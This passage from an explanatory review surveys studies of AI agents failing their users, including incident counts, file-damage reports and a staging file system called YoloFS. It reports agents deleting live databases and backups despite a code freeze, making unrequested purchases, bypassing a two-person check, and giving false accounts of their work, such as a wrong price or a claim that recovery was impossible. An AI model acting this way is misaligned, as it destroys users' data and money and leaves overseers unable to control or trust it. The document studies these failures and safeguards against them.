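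The survey's estimates of how many people have experienced each failure are also rough, since only 14 to 17 people rated each category. For example, one of 14 reported an exposure of private information, but the true share among similar users could be anywhere from below 1% to about a third. Some may also have had information exposed without knowing it.

Among people who had experienced a failure, the most common longer-term measure was changing their instructions to the agent, at 36% of measures. People who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest changing permissions. This is a little worrying, because agents often break instructions, whereas a harness can enforce a permission. Some people started checking more carefully. One participant discarded an agent's changes, redid the work by hand, and now reads the diffs instead of trusting the agent's summary. They rated the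 failure as only slightly serious, so severity ratings may understate how much work a failure causes.

Mittal and colleagues also searched for research on each kind of failure. They found 214 papers, benchmarks, workshops and similar items, of which only 20 dealt with agents acting on a user's behalf. Research tended to be less developed for the failures that more participants had experienced (correlation −0.46). For example, 11 of 17 participants had seen an agent run without making progress, but researchers haven't settled on a name for the problem. The search was probably incomplete, so some of these gaps may be smaller than they look.

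### Public incidents at low and high autonomy

Incident databases collect failures that attracted public attention. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two such databases into 12 kinds of failure. Its definition of an agent is broad enough to include chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot.

An incident counted as low autonomy if a person was involved in each action the system took, and as high autonomy if the system took the lead while the person delegated, approved or observed. There were 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy ones. All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels, and one incident could involve several kinds.

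| Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Example at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear role of the agent | 63 | 25 | Customers took a policy invented by a support agent called "Sam" as official |
| Unclear source of information | 184 | 40 | A coding tool allegedly reproduced open-source code without attribution |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | A user couldn't see which files a clean-up was removing |
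| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | An agent deleted a database despite an order to change nothing |
| Exceeding what the user delegated | 170 | 91 | A request to find eggs led to a purchase |
| Undetected failure | 114 | 38 | More than 170 apps went live with a faulty access check |
| No time to intervene | 6 | 54 | An agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds |
| Failed attempt to stop or take over | 25 | 17 | OpenClaw kept deleting Summer Yue's emails after she told it to stop |
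| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | An agent wiped a drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin |
| Behaviour that drifts over time | 43 | 13 | Customers gradually persuaded an agent running a vending business to give away stock |
| Authority that outgrows its purpose | 16 | 28 | An agent inherited an engineer's access and bypassed a two-person check |
| Unhealthy dependence | 49 | 5 | A driver barely touched the wheel for 37 minutes on Autopilot |

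As autonomy rises, the form of failures and the repairs they need change. At low autonomy, systems usually exceeded the request within a single output. When a student asked an image tool to make her headshot look more professional, it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. At high autonomy, a system can exceed the request by making a purchase the user didn't ask for. Correcting a false statement may be enough to repair a failure at low autonomy, but at high autonomy the system may have deleted something, which can be restored only if a copy survives.

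Wang and colleagues argue that lowering an agent's autonomy changes how it fails but not whether it fails. Their evidence can't establish this, because a collection of failures doesn't show how many tasks succeeded at each level of autonomy. Closer user involvement might still prevent many failures or make them less serious.

The finding that all 12 kinds occur at both levels is also partly a result of the method, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They developed the categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, so some of the differences could come from newer products or changes in what journalists cover.

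The list of categories seems fairly complete, but the counts are too low. The researchers checked a random sample of 280 database records that the search had not selected and found 23 more relevant incidents, all of which fitted the existing categories. At that rate, the search missed over 200 incidents.

### Seeing, stopping and undoing

Three well-known cases show how a user can lose control in different ways.

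**Seeing: an unrequested purchase.** In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the journalist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. To let it search, he logged it in to grocery services that had his credit card on file. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had spent $31.43 on eggs and delivery without asking him. Its report gave the price as $19.68.

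OpenAI said Operator should have asked for confirmation, which would have let Fowler see the purchase and refuse it. Instead, he first learned of it from his credit card app, which did not depend on the agent to report it.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

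This "code freeze" was only an instruction to the model, and nothing in the product enforced it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post that "there is no way to enforce a code freeze" in apps like Replit. He said the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. He tried anyway and succeeded. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation already described how to return a project, including its database, to an earlier state. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" deserves similar caution because it is also a self-report.

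Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better recovery, and a planning mode that changes nothing. Separating the databases seems the most useful for stopping an agent, because if it works, an agent that ignores an instruction still can't reach the live data.

Nick Davidov, whose case appeared earlier, had given Claude Cowork permission to delete temporary Office files. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a message in which the agent later explained that its script had deleted a folder of family photos because it had mistaken the folder for an empty one.

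Wang and colleagues use this case as an example of limited visibility, because Davidov couldn't see which files the agent was deleting. But the agent did report the mistake, and the remaining problem was recovering the photos. The command had bypassed the Trash. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, Apple's backup program and standard recovery tools also failed. Apple's support staff then told him about an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days. That feature would not have helped if the family had first looked for the photos two months later.

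Recovery is part of oversight because it is often the only control left after an unwanted action. It requires a copy that the agent can't delete, and the user has to know the copy exists and notice the loss before the copy expires. Lemkin had a working copy, but the agent told him he didn't. Davidov learned about his copy from Apple. In the nine-second deletion, the agent erased the backups along with the database.

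### Damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file misuse, which show how often recovery fails in cases like these. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 come from GitHub, where developers report software problems. Of the 290, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 identify a weakness without showing that it caused harm.

Among the cases of harm or attack in which the outcome was known, 31% were easy to recover from, 29% took considerable effort to recover from, 17% led to partial loss, and 23% led to total loss. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. It admitted the harm in 21% and gave a false account in 11%.

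Most users noticed the damage immediately (83%), while 10% noticed later and 8% never did. These figures are weak evidence of how often users notice damage in general, because the reports leave out most unnoticed damage, and the cases that users never noticed come from security researchers. The figures therefore don't necessarily contradict the survey, in which people expected serious failures to be harder to notice.

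Problems with user review contributed to the failures in 105 of the 290 reports (36%). In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had turned off permission prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed decision, and a few reports involved both problems. Many of these users had no prompt to read, so more careful reading would not have helped them. Weaknesses in the harness contributed to the failures in 218 reports and mistakes by the model in 168, with some reports counted in more than one category.

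### Staging changes until the user accepts them

Zhong and colleagues' remedy is YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the user's files. It stages each change, holding it separately until the user accepts it. The agent sees its changes as if they had already been applied, so it can keep working. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and can commit the changes, discard them or leave them for later. The agent can't commit its own changes.

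Suppose an agent on a laptop deletes a folder of old videos and edits a list of projects.

| Step | What the agent sees | What happens to the real files |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the folder | The folder is gone | The folder stays where it is |
| Agent edits the list | The edited list | The original stays, and the edited copy goes into a separate store |
| User discards the changes | The original folder and list | Nothing changes |
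| User commits the changes instead | No folder, and the edited list | The folder disappears, and the edited list replaces the original |

One drawback for someone short of disk space is that deleting files frees no space until the user commits the deletion.

YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. If a clean-up script removes something unexpected, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try another approach. The abandoned steps stay in the record, so the user can still inspect them.

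Staging can't reverse everything. About 17% of the cases of harm or attack involved leaked secrets, and restoring a file doesn't help once an agent has read a password or sent it to someone. YoloFS therefore asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files, and the user can save the decision as a rule. Staging files might have saved Davidov's photos, but it can't recall an email, restore a database on a remote server or cancel a purchase like Fowler's eggs.

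### How well staging worked in tests

In a test of YoloFS, Claude Code worked on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. For example, a tool for checking code also deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the damage as a normal part of the job, as when a script copied a source folder to a new location and then deleted the original. YoloFS still kept those changes staged, so a user could have rejected them.

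No real users took part, so the tests don't show whether people would have caught the three that the agent accepted. Damage that looks normal to an agent may also look normal to a person. The projects also had no more than 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot. Cleaning up a real laptop could produce a list of thousands of changes.

On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed the user's permission an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it. That count leaves out the final review, so the tests don't show how much of the user's time YoloFS would save overall.

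Staging lets users judge the effects of a command instead of its text. But someone who commits everything without reading the list can still lose the files for good. A delay before permanent deletion, like iCloud's 30 days, would protect against that mistake.

### Why the rankings differ

Each kind of source gives a different picture of the most common failures.

| Source | Failure at or near the top | What the source tends to pick up |
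|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | Running without progress (15% of failures) | Problems annoying or interesting enough to post about |
| Survey of 73 users | Agreeing with the user against the evidence (15 of 17 people) | Problems that people notice and recognise from a description |
| Public incidents | Exceeding what the user delegated (38% of incidents) | Serious or newsworthy harm |
| File-damage reports | Overwriting or otherwise changing files (44% of cases) | Damage to files that developers and security researchers report |

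Different categories explain some of the disagreement between sources, but the rankings differ even when the categories are the same. Mittal and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between how often each category appeared on Reddit and how many survey participants had experienced it. Exposed information accounted for 2.5% of the failures on Reddit, while 17% of the file-damage cases involved leaked secrets. The file-damage collection includes attacks demonstrated by security researchers, who look for leaks that ordinary users would miss.

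None of these sources shows how often an agent fails per task. About 2.7% of the Reddit posts described a failure, but many of the others were not about a particular task. Someone might also run 500 tasks without trouble and post only about the one that fails. Survey respondents reported whether they had ever experienced a failure, not how many tasks they had delegated.

Wang and colleagues want incident databases to record how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, and whether the user could undo the result. These details would make incidents easier to compare. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would also need to count the tasks that seemed to go well and check a random sample of them for unreported damage.
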